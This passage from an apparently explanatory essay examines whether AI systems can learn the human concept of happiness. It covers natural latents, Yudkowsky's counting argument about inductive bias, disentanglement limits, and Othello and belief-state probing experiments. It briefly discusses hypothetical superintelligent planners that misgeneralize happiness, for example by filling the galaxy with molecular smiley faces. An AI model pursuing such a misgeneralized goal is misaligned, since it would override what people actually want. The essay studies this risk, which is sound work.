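| 25 | 0.04% | 99.9% | 0.002 bits |

With one trace each, the bound is 1.44 bits, which is more than the initial 1 bit of uncertainty, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Wentworth and Lorell make a similar point about a die with an unknown bias. A single roll gives little information about the bias, but two batches of 500 rolls give nearly the same estimate of it. A mood that runs through a chapter is therefore a better candidate for a natural latent than one that shows up in a single short post.

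Real traces also share causes other than mood. A gushing writer sounds happy on most days, so two messages by that writer would still resemble each other even after accounting for mood. Mood alone would then fail mediation. Mood and writing style together might pass, because a reader can recover both from enough text. But the theorem would then guarantee a translation of the pair, and would not identify mood as a separate concept.

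A different failure matters more for happiness. Suppose messages sent from the theme park queue reveal exactly how visitors feel at that moment, while reviews reveal exactly how they remember the day, and the feeling and the memory match for 80 per cent of visitors. Alice uses "happy" for the feeling and Bob uses it for the memory. Both concepts satisfy mediation, because the messages and reviews are related only through the link between feeling and memory. Alice and Bob can make identical predictions about every message and review. But someone who knows only whether a visitor is happy in Alice's sense can predict whether that visitor is happy in Bob's sense with at most 80 per cent accuracy. Neither concept satisfies redundancy, so a translation between them isn't guaranteed.

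This makes Wentworth and Tyre's disagreement about clusters more precise. Different predictors should have concepts of happiness that translate well where pleasant feeling, fond memory and satisfaction nearly always occur together. But two predictors can be equally accurate and still have different concepts of happiness in cases where some of these occur without the others.

### A critique and some replies

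In 2023, before this theorem appeared, *Natural Abstractions* by Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan set out the hypothesis in detail and criticised the work behind it. They agreed that most possible ways of summarising the world are useless and that no sensible system would learn them. They were less sure how far the useful ones overlap between systems. They also pointed out that the hypothesis doesn't require every system to have every concept. People who have never seen snow may have no concept of it, but they learn the concept from a few examples once they need it.

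Their most important objection for the question of happiness is that the mathematics covers how much information a system has, but not how the system encodes it. For example, some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The output of such a function can contain all the information in the input without helping anyone find the input. Wentworth agreed and said this had become the main focus of the work.

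The 2025 theorem doesn't remove the difficulty. A person's molecular state accounts for the connections between that person's messages, so it can serve as Bob's latent. The theorem then guarantees that the state determines the mood to a good approximation, but the function that extracts the mood may be as complicated as the embedding that the simulation lacked.

Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect some systems to learn natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest latent that satisfies mediation, because every other such latent contains it. A system that has to pass information through a narrow channel would therefore tend to send the natural latent. It is also the largest latent that satisfies redundancy, so a system that must cope with missing or unreliable inputs would tend to track it. Language models face both pressures to some extent, but Wentworth and Lorell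 did not prove that such systems tend to learn natural latents.

Jenner and colleagues also objected that the definitions depend on how one divides the world into parts. For example, if two particles on a line are always on the same side of zero, each particle's position reveals which side the other is on, so the positions share information. But a physicist could instead describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, which may share no information at all. Wentworth replied that there is a preferred division, because things mostly affect what is near them, and no sensible observer would mix together variables from five distant places. His critics remained tentatively sceptical, since describing many particles by their centre of mass seems reasonable. The 2025 theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the parts. For text this seems a fairly safe assumption,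 since words come in order and documents are separate, although a person and a model might still divide a long document differently.

Another objection, from Jenner and colleagues, was that useful concepts matter at moderate distances, while one of Wentworth's early results, the telephone theorem, concerns infinite ones. The theorem describes a chain in which each link depends only on the one before, so information about the start can only stay the same or shrink. If the chain is infinitely long, the information that survives to the far end is carried by quantities that pass unchanged from link to link. But the speed of a rotating gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, and not to anyone in another galaxy. Moods are an even clearer case, since Dana's relief may shape the whole evening and have no noticeable effect a year later. Wentworth accepted this point and later found the finite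 case harder than expected. The approximate theorem answers the objection, because it applies to finite amounts of data and quantifies the error.

The critics also found no theorem showing that different systems converge on the same concepts, or that these concepts are separate from one another. Both the gear's speed of rotation and its temperature can be measured from any patch of it, but so can any weighted mixture of the two. The mathematics defined the shared information as a whole and did not divide it into concepts. Wentworth largely agreed and admitted to having overstated one result. This matters for happiness because pleasure and satisfaction can be mixed in any proportion, and the 2025 theorem gives no reason to prefer the mixture that English speakers call happiness.

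Wentworth had always described the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim that needs testing. But almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test it, Jenner and colleagues found no major experiments. Wentworth had run some fairly simple checks on networks that classify handwritten digits. Other researchers' results were mixed. Different image networks often develop similar internal parts, but some features appear in only one network. Copies of the language model BERT from separate training runs performed differently on new tasks. In a study of mathematical operations, networks with the same design learned different representations even when they saw the same data in the same order.

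Wentworth and Lorell read the evidence more favourably. They point out that children learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible unless they had already worked out most of the likely meanings. They also note that engineers can often merge separately trained networks into one that works. Both observations suggest a good deal of convergence, but they don't show how closely concepts of happiness match in unusual cases.

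### Concepts behind the next word

The objection about encoding asks for a result on how a system stores a concept, and there is one for language models. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, start from a simple picture of how text comes about. A set of concepts, c, lies behind each passage, and each concept takes one of a limited number of values. Mood might be one of these concepts and topic another, and they may influence each other in any way. The concepts produce both the context, which is the text so far, and the next token:

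p(context, next token) = Σ p(c) × p(context | c) × p(next token | c), summed over every combination of concepts c

In this picture, the context and the next token are independent given the concepts, which is the mediation condition again. This is a strong assumption, because the concepts have to include grammar, spelling, style and everything else that connects the context to the next token.

The other half of the argument is the model's last step. A language model turns the context into a list of activations, f, and holds a list of weights, g, for every token. It multiplies the matching entries of f and g and adds up the results. The higher this sum, the more probable the token:

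p(next token | context) = exp(f · g) ÷ (the total of exp(f · g) over all tokens)

Liu and colleagues assume that training has worked perfectly, so that this formula gives the true probabilities. The picture of text gives the same probabilities in terms of concepts, so the two expressions must be equal. Taking logarithms and subtracting the equation for one token from the equation for another removes the total at the bottom of the formula. Each pair of tokens then gives one linear equation for f. If enough tokens have sufficiently different weights, the equations can be solved:

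f(context) ≈ A × [log p(c₁ | context), log p(c₂ | context), …] + b

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are all the possible combinations of concepts, and A and b are numbers that don't depend on the context. The probabilities on the right-hand side are those an ideal reader would assign to each combination after seeing the text so far. The model's activations are weighted sums of the logarithms of these probabilities. The relation is exact if the context and the next token together determine the concepts, and approximate if they leave a little doubt.

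This would explain why simple measurements of concepts often work. Suppose two versions of a passage differ only in the character's mood, and an ideal reader would be nearly certain of the mood in both. The difference between the model's activations on the two versions then points in roughly the same direction as for any other such pair. Liu and colleagues use this to explain why subtraction yields a direction for a concept, why a linear probe can read the concept, and why adding the direction changes the output as though the model assigned a higher probability to the concept applying. Their result predicts directions like the happy vector that Sofroniew and colleagues found by subtraction.

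The result recovers the concepts only in mixed form, because nobody knows the numbers in A. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 possible combinations, but one of the language models in the study has only 4,096 activations in its last layer. Different sets of probabilities for the combinations can therefore produce the same activations. Liu and colleagues leave it to future work to separate the mixture and find the probability of a single concept.

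The approximate version also requires a large set of tokens for which knowing which one came next hardly changes the probabilities of the underlying concepts. That seems reasonable for "table" and "chair", but much less so for "laugh" and "cry". Liu and colleagues call this condition challenging to verify rigorously and suggest that a weaker one might be enough.

The proof is also limited to a model's last layer. Researchers often find concepts in the middle layers, and some of these concepts fade or change before the output. So the proof doesn't apply directly to many of the layers where researchers look for emotions.

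Liu and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data, where they knew the true concepts. They trained small networks to predict a hidden part of the data from the rest. Linear probes recovered the concepts more accurately when the visible data revealed more about them, as the theory predicts.

The true concepts in real language models are unknown, so the test had to be indirect. Liu and colleagues used 27 contrasts between words, such as "actor" and "actress" or "April" and the French "avril". For each contrast, they computed the average difference in activations and separately trained a linear classifier to tell the two sides apart. The theory predicts that each classifier should align with the difference for its own contrast and much less with the differences for other contrasts. They found this pattern in models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families. But most of the contrasts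 are grammatical and none is an emotion, so the test supports the general idea but provides little evidence about happiness.

The derivation also assumes that human-interpretable concepts lie behind the text. It would also work for any other hidden variables that met the same conditions, including ones that no person would recognise. The result therefore explains how a model would store human concepts if those concepts generate the text, but the reasons to think they do still come from arguments like Wentworth's. Liu and colleagues also assume perfect prediction, whereas Wentworth and Lorell assume only that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. Several concepts may fit a finite amount of training text equally well, and counting arguments and impossibility results against the hypothesis start from this possibility.

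## Why training data may leave the concept undetermined

The dispute over whether examples can determine a machine's concept of happiness is older than language models. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard proposed that engineers give future AI systems an innate love of all humans. He distrusted fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because rules are ambiguous and a very intelligent machine might look for loopholes in them. Built-in values would instead guide what the machine learned to do, much as hunger and pain guide animals.

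Hibbard proposed that engineers first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative when they were unhappy. He also wanted to reward these machines for the happiness they predicted people would have later, and for measures such as health and wealth. He warned against reducing everything to one number such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average through the deaths of unhappy people.

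Yudkowsky objected in a 2006 draft book chapter that a system that had learned to recognise smiles might also treat a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile, and that a superintelligent one might then fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied in *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), a message to several mailing lists, that anyone who could build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that it would not mistake tiny smiley faces for human smiles. Hibbard also pointed to a revised design from 2004, in which the machine would keep updating its recognition of happiness and would learn from people's agreement. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard added that Yudkowsky's example was contradictory because it requires an AI that can control a galaxy but can't tell a smiley face from a human face.

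Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) answers the charge by separating two tasks. A program only has to notice that two images contain different pixels to tell a smiley face from a human face. Deciding whether the smiley face is an example of a smile requires extending a category beyond the examples the program learned from, and nothing in the new image marks it as a positive or negative case. A superintelligence could therefore know every difference between the two faces and still group them together. This resolves the contradiction but gives no reason to expect the wrong grouping. Yudkowsky thought the 2004 design had the same weakness, because the machine might mass-produce things that, by its own standards, resemble programmers agreeing that they see happiness.

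### Counting the possible concepts

Yudkowsky begins his argument for expecting trouble by counting possible concepts. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels. Each pixel is black or white, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. In this argument, a concept is any way of sorting the images into those that fit it and those that don't. Each image can go in either group, so there are 2^(2^65,536) concepts.

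*Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, another of Yudkowsky's essays from 2008, gives the example of teaching a machine which days are good for tennis. The sky can be sunny, cloudy or rainy, while temperature, humidity and wind take two values each. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 kinds of day and 2^24 = 16,777,216 possible concepts. Labelling a new kind of day rules out half of the concepts that remain. But half of the surviving concepts always include any given unseen kind of day and half exclude it, even when 23 kinds have been labelled and only two concepts are left. A learner that gave all the concepts equal weight would therefore learn nothing about kinds of day it hadn't seen.

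So a learner has to favour some concepts in advance, a preference called its inductive bias. Suppose it considers only rules that fix some attributes and ignore the others, such as "warm and humid, whatever the sky and wind". There are 108 of these, plus one rule that rejects every day. Adding water temperature as a fifth attribute raises the total to only 325, and about nine examples can pick out one rule if each example rules out half of the remaining rules (2^9 = 512). But the learner can never learn "sunny or warm", because that is not a rule of this type. Yudkowsky concluded that learning is "nearly all inductive bias", because the bias rules out vastly more concepts than the evidence does.

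*Magical Categories* applies this to Hibbard's machine. In Yudkowsky's example, a system trains on eleven labelled images and later, as a superintelligence, meets eleven new ones. Two of the ways to sort them are:

| Images | Label in training | The sorting people want | Another sorting that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 smiles | Smile | Smile | Smile |
| 4 frowns, 2 cats, a boat and a car | Not a smile | Not a smile | Not a smile |
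| 1 new smile | None | Smile | Smile |
| 2 new frowns, 2 new cats, 2 galaxies, 2 nanofactories | None | Not a smile | Not a smile |
| 2 molecular smiley faces | None | Not a smile | Smile |

Both sortings agree with every label, and so do the other 2,046 ways to sort the eleven new images. The system's inductive bias determines which one it learns, but which one is correct depends on what people wanted the category for. Hibbard rejects the molecular smiley face at once because it doesn't help make people happy. Someone sorting paintings by expression might say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, even though the smile is made of paint.

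Yudkowsky also retold an old, possibly untrue story about a neural network the US Army wanted for spotting camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained it on 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without, and it then sorted another 100 photographs perfectly. In the Pentagon's tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Because tanks and clouds went together in all 200 photographs, no test on those photographs could have revealed the mistake. Hibbard objected that the proposal had never relied on networks like the army's, but the counting argument applies to any learner.

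### Borders that depend on values

Yudkowsky thinks concepts such as happiness are harder to teach than most because people use their values to decide which cases count. A new kind of case can depend on values that made no difference in earlier cases. His example was Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to keep her alive artificially. An AI trained on labelled photographs of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not learn whether ending Schiavo's life support would be murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations people raised about Schiavo would not have affected the labels, and the AI could not learn those considerations from them.

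Happiness has borders of this kind too. In nearly every past case where someone seemed to be having fun, a conscious person with a body really was having fun. Ordinary examples therefore can't separate "enjoys this" from "behaves exactly like someone who enjoys this", though Tyre would be horrified by an AI that confused the two. Hibbard didn't think happiness was simple either. His later paper *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design* says that machines would have to learn to cope with "ambiguities of human happiness", such as conflicts between people.

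### What the count leaves open

The number of possible concepts, 2^(2^65,536), shows that a learner needs an inductive bias. Concluding that a machine's bias will differ from the human one where it matters requires a further premise. Almost all of these concepts are arbitrary lists with no pattern, and writing one down would take 2^65,536 bits, more than any brain or network could hold. Yudkowsky also noted that the observable universe is too small for any learner to consider most of them. Every real learner is therefore limited to fairly regular concepts. People teach one another words such as "smile" with a handful of examples, even though the number of possible concepts is the same for them.

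Yudkowsky supports that premise by arguing that most of what a child learns from its surroundings depends on machinery the child already has. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a written conversation with the blogger Scott Alexander, he compared this to the way some animals grow thicker fur in cold weather. The cold does not contain instructions for growing fur, and another species in the same weather might grow none. On this view, people agree about new smiles because they share a brain design and many values, and a neural network shares neither.

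A network that has already learned to predict human text starts from a very different position than Hibbard's machine, which was to learn happiness from labelled faces and voices. Suppose pretraining leaves a model with a million concepts that the labels might refer to. If each labelled example rules out half of those remaining, 20 examples are enough to single out one (2^20 is 1,048,576). *Magical Categories* concludes that a solution has to go beyond learning from labelled examples. Pretraining does this, though probably not in the way Yudkowsky had in mind.

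This solution works only if the human concept is among the million concepts and the examples separate it from its rivals. "A person smiling" and "a smile-shaped thing" are both useful concepts, so a pretrained model may well have both. Photographs of people smiling fit either concept, so examples of statues, masks and emoticons are needed to distinguish them. Someone has to think of including such examples, which is easy for smiley faces now that Yudkowsky has pointed them out, but much harder for cases that nobody has imagined.

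Text also covers far more unusual cases than a set of labelled photographs could. Novels often describe forced smiles and people who hide their joy. Philosophers and science-fiction writers have discussed drugs that make people content, simulated people, and robots that only act happy. *Magical Categories* is itself on the public web, including its judgment that molecular smiley faces don't count as happiness. A model trained to predict such text gets evidence about how people classify cases that have never occurred. It also gets evidence about how people argue when they disagree, which the Greek photographs could not provide.

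Some new cases are unsettled for people too. Americans disagreed about Terri Schiavo, and participants in the vignette studies disagreed about whether a contented wrongdoer is happy. A model that predicted the same disagreement would have learned the human concept, including its gaps. Yudkowsky's argument is weaker here as a claim about understanding, since there may be no settled answer for the model to miss. The argument still applies to a planner, which can't leave the question open. A planner that fills the world with one kind of thing has in effect settled whether that thing is happy, perhaps before people have thought about it.

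### Identical data, different factors

The difficulty can be stated exactly when there are no labels at all. Researchers often assume that a few hidden factors produce the data, as an object's shape, colour and position produce a picture of it. A representation is "disentangled" if a change in one factor changes only one number in the representation. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can learn such a representation from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the data and the model.

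An example with two factors shows why. Suppose that what people write depends on their pleasant feelings, p, and their satisfaction with life, s. Suppose also that p and s are independent and that each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The probability density for a person with a given p and s is then:

density = (1/2π) × exp(−(p² + s²)/2)

This depends only on p² + s², the squared distance from the centre. On a chart with p along one axis and s along the other, people form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

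u = (p + s)/√2 and v = (s − p)/√2

Since u² + v² = p² + s², the new factors u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curves. We can call u overall wellbeing and v how far satisfaction exceeds pleasure. They can explain any text that p and s explain, because p = (u − v)/√2 and s = (u + v)/√2. The same texts would appear in the same proportions whether p and s or u and v were the real causes of what people write. A learner that sees only the texts can't tell which pair is real. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that even an infinite amount of data would not help.

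The choice affects who counts as happy. If one learner classifies people as happy when p is above 0 and another does so when u is above 0, they classify a quarter of the population differently, because the two axes are 45 degrees apart out of a possible 180. For instance, someone with p = 1 and s = −2 feels good but is very dissatisfied. The first learner classifies this person as happy, but the second does not, because u is about −0.7.

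A rotation works here because the cloud is round, but the theorem also covers other shapes. If the factors are spread evenly between two limits, one can stretch each into a bell curve, rotate them, and squeeze the results back to an even spread. Locatello and colleagues proved that for two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many alternative sets fit the data equally well, with every new factor depending on all the old ones. The theorem does not cover real pleasure and satisfaction, which are correlated, but Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for correlated factors.

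The theorem does not apply under some assumptions. If the data are weighted sums of independent factors that don't follow bell curves, a method called independent component analysis can recover the factors, apart from their order and scale. Suppose p and s are spread evenly over a square. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond, and at the corner where u is largest, v must be 0. So u and v are no longer independent, and the learner can reject them. In general, this test fails when the factors combine in more complicated ways.

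Knowing how examples are related can help too. For instance, successive frames of a video usually show the same objects in slightly different positions. Labels can directly identify the real factors, and a network's design may happen to favour them.

Locatello and colleagues checked whether popular methods had a helpful bias of this last kind. They used six methods to train more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images whose true factors they knew. The settings and the random starting point seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. The models were small and learned to compress and rebuild pictures, so the result is weak evidence about how a large language model would organise what it learns from text.

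The theorem also weakens Wentworth's claim less than it may seem to. In the two-factor example, a system that stores u and v still contains pleasure, which is the direction (u − v)/√2, and a probe could read it. But nothing in the system marks that direction as special. Human text may do so, since people use "happy", "pleased" and "satisfied" in different contexts. If they use "pleased" whenever p is high, the rule for the word involves one factor in the original description and two in the rotated one. A learner biased towards rules with few factors would then tend towards the original description, and the word would work much like a label. The positive results on natural latents and next-token prediction also depend on extra assumptions about the data.

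### Whether the concepts would be alien

Much therefore depends on how closely a network's inductive bias resembles the human one. Yudkowsky was very pessimistic about this in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He thought that even if people could see what lay behind the billions of numbers inside GPT-3, a language model from 2020, they would probably find nothing that translates well into human thinking. He also doubted that training on human text would help much, because a dataset contains people's words but not the underlying thought processes. But he allowed an exception for systems powerful enough to contain "inner intelligences figuring out the humans". This exception is significant because a system that works out what people think and feel needs some way to represent it.

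In a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky gave "easy to understand" as an example of a concept that depends on the thinker's make-up. An AI might lack this concept because it may have nothing that corresponds to effort. Another commenter suggested that many human values depend on the thinker in this way because of emotional states such as happiness. A third replied that anything that predicts people has to model what goes on inside them, regardless of how it works itself.

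That reply seems right for moods, since a model doesn't need to feel relief to work out that Dana is relieved. The reply is weaker for cases that people could judge only by consulting their own values and have not yet judged, because no text records their verdict.

Wentworth described what would follow if the alien view were correct. In an extreme version, translating a human concept faithfully into the system's own terms would produce something too long to fit inside the system. Measurements of concepts inside models would then be rough correlations at best, and would fail in unfamiliar situations. The view is therefore partly testable, which weakens the complaint by Mechanize's founders, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares explain every observation after the fact and predict nothing in advance. They also noted that the supposedly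 alien behaviour in the book's supporting material, such as a chatbot's antisemitic outbursts, is recognisably human. An AI that imitates human vices has presumably learned something about them, but this is little evidence about how it would classify a case no human has met.

By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares were emphasizing what an AI will care about. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they compare the benefit of human data to that of giving monkeys at typewriters an easier task. If the monkeys only have to produce the first act of *Hamlet*, and someone corrects their typing errors, their chances improve astronomically but are still hopeless. But this comparison is about getting an AI to care about a human concept in exactly the right way, which requires much more than having the concept.

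The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic, replied in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* that pretraining on human text probably gives AI systems many human-like concepts early on. Carlsmith noted that researchers often find recognisable concepts inside models, but warned of serious selection effects, because researchers are more likely to look for, notice and report concepts they already have words for. Carlsmith also argued that a system can sort cases somewhat strangely and still be reliable enough to use. Image classifiers, for example, make mistakes on doctored pictures that would not fool a person, but work well on most others. Even so, Carlsmith thought it quite plausible that current systems' motivations would turn out to be alien.

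Claude Sonnet 4.5 has emotion vectors that respond to feelings the text never names. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the alien view, which holds that nothing inside a model translates into human terms. A weaker version could still be true, in which a model's concept of happiness matches the human one in familiar cases but differs in cases that neither the training text nor the researchers' tests cover.

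## Experiments where the true concept is known in advance

Nobody can list everything that the text of a novel or a newspaper depends on, so researchers can't directly check whether a language model has recovered it. They get around this by choosing a hidden quantity, such as the position in a board game, generating data that depends on it, and training a network on the data alone. Then they look for the quantity in the network's activations. If they find it, they can change it there and see whether the network's predictions change to match.

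### A board the network never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. To work out which moves are legal, a player needs to know where each disc is and its current colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on the move lists of 20 million random but legal games of Othello. Its vocabulary had 60 "words", one for each square where a player can move. The data contained no description of the grid, the colours or the rules. After training, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before. Memorising games can't explain this, because another model, trained on games that never used one of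 the four possible opening moves, had an error rate of 0.02 per cent on games it had not seen.

Simple linear probes for black and white discs did badly, so Li and colleagues used a small neural network as the probe. In the best layer, it misclassified only 1.7 per cent of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified at least 25 per cent in an untrained model, so the probe was not computing the board by itself. A model trained on only about 140,000 championship games represented the board less accurately, and the probe misclassified at least 9.4 per cent of squares.

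In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a linear probe could read 99.6 per cent of Othello squares correctly when they labelled each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of black or white. These labels probably suit the model's task better because the same rule for legal moves then applies to both players.

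Both teams also changed the model's internal representation of the board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one disc changed to a different colour, while Nanda and colleagues simply added a direction to the activations. Both teams then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed.

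| Study | Change to the board | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Recolour a disc, position possible in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues | Recolour a disc, position impossible in play | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Recolour a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The impossible positions are the most persuasive evidence because no legal game leads to them. The model can't have learned from its training data which moves follow them, so it must have applied something general to the altered board.

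In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that the models learned very similar board features. Using a method that needs no labels, the researchers matched these features to the real board with up to 99 per cent accuracy. Wentworth's hypothesis predicts this kind of convergence, although moods are less clearly defined than Othello boards.

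### Keeping track of a hidden state

Hidden Markov models are a better comparison for mood than Othello, where the moves determine the board exactly. A reader can only infer a mood, and it may change along the way. Similarly, a hidden Markov model has a hidden state that changes at random from one step to the next and influences each token that appears.

Suppose a character in a story is either happy or unhappy. The mood carries over from one sentence to the next with probability 0.9, and a sentence matches the mood with probability 0.8. A reader who starts with no idea and sees a cheerful sentence should put the chance of happiness at 80 per cent. By the next sentence the mood may have changed, so the figure drops to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 per cent. If that sentence is gloomy, the reader should update again:

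P(happy) = (0.74 × 0.2) ÷ (0.74 × 0.2 + 0.26 × 0.8) ≈ 42 per cent

If the two sentences were in the opposite order, the answer would be 58 per cent. A good predictor therefore has to account for the order of the sentences as well as the number of cheerful ones. Researchers call the full set of probabilities over the hidden states a belief state, whether or not a network believes anything.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) looked for belief states in small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. One of the processes it used has three hidden states and can produce three different letters. A belief state for this process is three probabilities, one for each hidden state, that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The points an ideal reader would pass through form a fractal,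 a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

Shai and colleagues used linear regression to predict the three probabilities from the network's 64 activations, and the same fractal appeared. It emerged gradually during training. A regression fitted to 20 per cent of the inputs also worked on the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the regression.

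In this process, however, the next-letter probabilities contain the same information as the belief state, so a network might represent only those probabilities. In a second process, the two contain different information. This process produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but it is needed to predict the third. Distances between the network's activations matched distances between the ideal belief states closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and distances between next-bit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network was therefore keeping information that it would need only later. This information was spread across layers, so the researchers had to combine the layers to find it.

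This addresses the worry that next-token training rewards only shallow knowledge of what comes next. If Dana feels relieved on the first page but hides the good news from a friend for three pages, a model that discarded information about Dana's relief would predict the fourth page less accurately.

Shai and colleagues did not alter the belief states, and their networks were tiny. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, extended the work to six open language models, the largest with about nine billion parameters. Without further training, they gave each model a prompt of 20,000 letters from a hidden Markov process and let it work out the pattern as it read. Across 40 processes, linear probes recovered the belief states from the best layers with R² values of 0.83 to 0.99.

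They then replaced the belief state in the activations at the last ten letters with a different one. The models' predictions moved towards those the new belief state implied, while inserting a random belief state did not have this effect. Balcells and colleagues note that changing a belief state usually also changes the next-letter probabilities it implies, so it remains unclear whether the rest of the information in the belief state affects later predictions. They also chose processes with low randomness and a distinctive geometry, so other processes may give weaker results.

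In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) hid a variable in ordinary-looking prose, which is closer to a story than strings of random letters are. Jerpelea compared the variable to the emotion that drifts through a story. An existing language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight unrelated directions. At each token, the active direction had a 0.05 probability of moving to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a small new model on the text alone.

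A linear probe on the new model identified the active direction 57.7 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 12.5 per cent, and an ideal reader with full access to the model that wrote the text would score 76.2 per cent. Of the 2,520 possible circular orders of the eight states, the true one best fitted the model's average activations. The model learned this order only from which state tended to follow which. Something similar could help explain why emotion vectors form a circle. If characters in fiction usually pass from delight to contentment on the way to gloom, a model might place the three in that order without representing how any of them feels.

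Text usually has several hidden causes at once, and a network could store them separately or store every combination. Five independent variables with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so a belief state over the combinations needs 242 numbers, while five separate belief states need only ten in total. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that transformers tend to store the variables separately even when they have ample room for every combination. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), the hidden causes are two agents that interact. The researchers found the belief state about each agent in its own part of the activations and could replace one without the other. Theorems show that unlabelled data alone can't guarantee such a separation, so the networks' inductive bias must be helping. A model of fiction would benefit from the same separation, because one character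 is often happy about something that makes another miserable.

All these experiments recover the hidden process only in a limited sense, because many different processes can generate the same sequences. Shai and colleagues expect a network to learn the smallest one that gives the best predictions. If the process a researcher wrote down contains a distinction that never affects any token, learning that distinction would not improve the network's predictions.

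### Good prediction from many local rules

In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other things. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network would also go from predicting orbits to learning the law behind them. The team trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the positions of planets in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

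Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the network a little further to output this force, then searched for the formula that best described its outputs. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

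A simple calculation shows how wrong rules can predict well. Between r = 1 and r = 1.1, a straight line through the two end points stays within about 0.7 per cent of 1/r². A patchwork of such lines could cover every distance in the training data, but each line works only near the distances it was fitted to. At r = 2, where the true value is 0.25, the first line gives about −0.74, which would mean that the sun pushes the planet away.

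The Othello models contain shortcuts too. Nanda and colleagues expected their model to compute the board state in its earlier layers and the legal moves in later ones. In the second half of the game, it often computed the legal moves before the board state. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet changing the model's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, which suggests that the model used both the shortcut and the board state.

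Vafa and colleagues also tested what Othello models do when they learn something new. They gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, trained a model on a small sample of games, and looked at the labels it gave to other games. If the model relies on the board, two games that reach the same position should get the same label. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 whether or not it had first learned to predict moves. Its score for telling different positions apart was lower after that training (0.62) than without it (0.84). The models tended to treat two boards as the same if the boards allowed the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues write that a model often recovers only "enough of" the board to work out which moves are legal.

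These results are compatible with a probe that reads nearly every square correctly. The probe shows that the information is present, while the labelling test shows which information the model uses when it learns from a few examples. Tyre's proposal to teach an AI happiness with examples depends on which information the model uses, because a model could represent happiness accurately and still generalize from the examples by some other concept, such as whether people would write approvingly about the scene.

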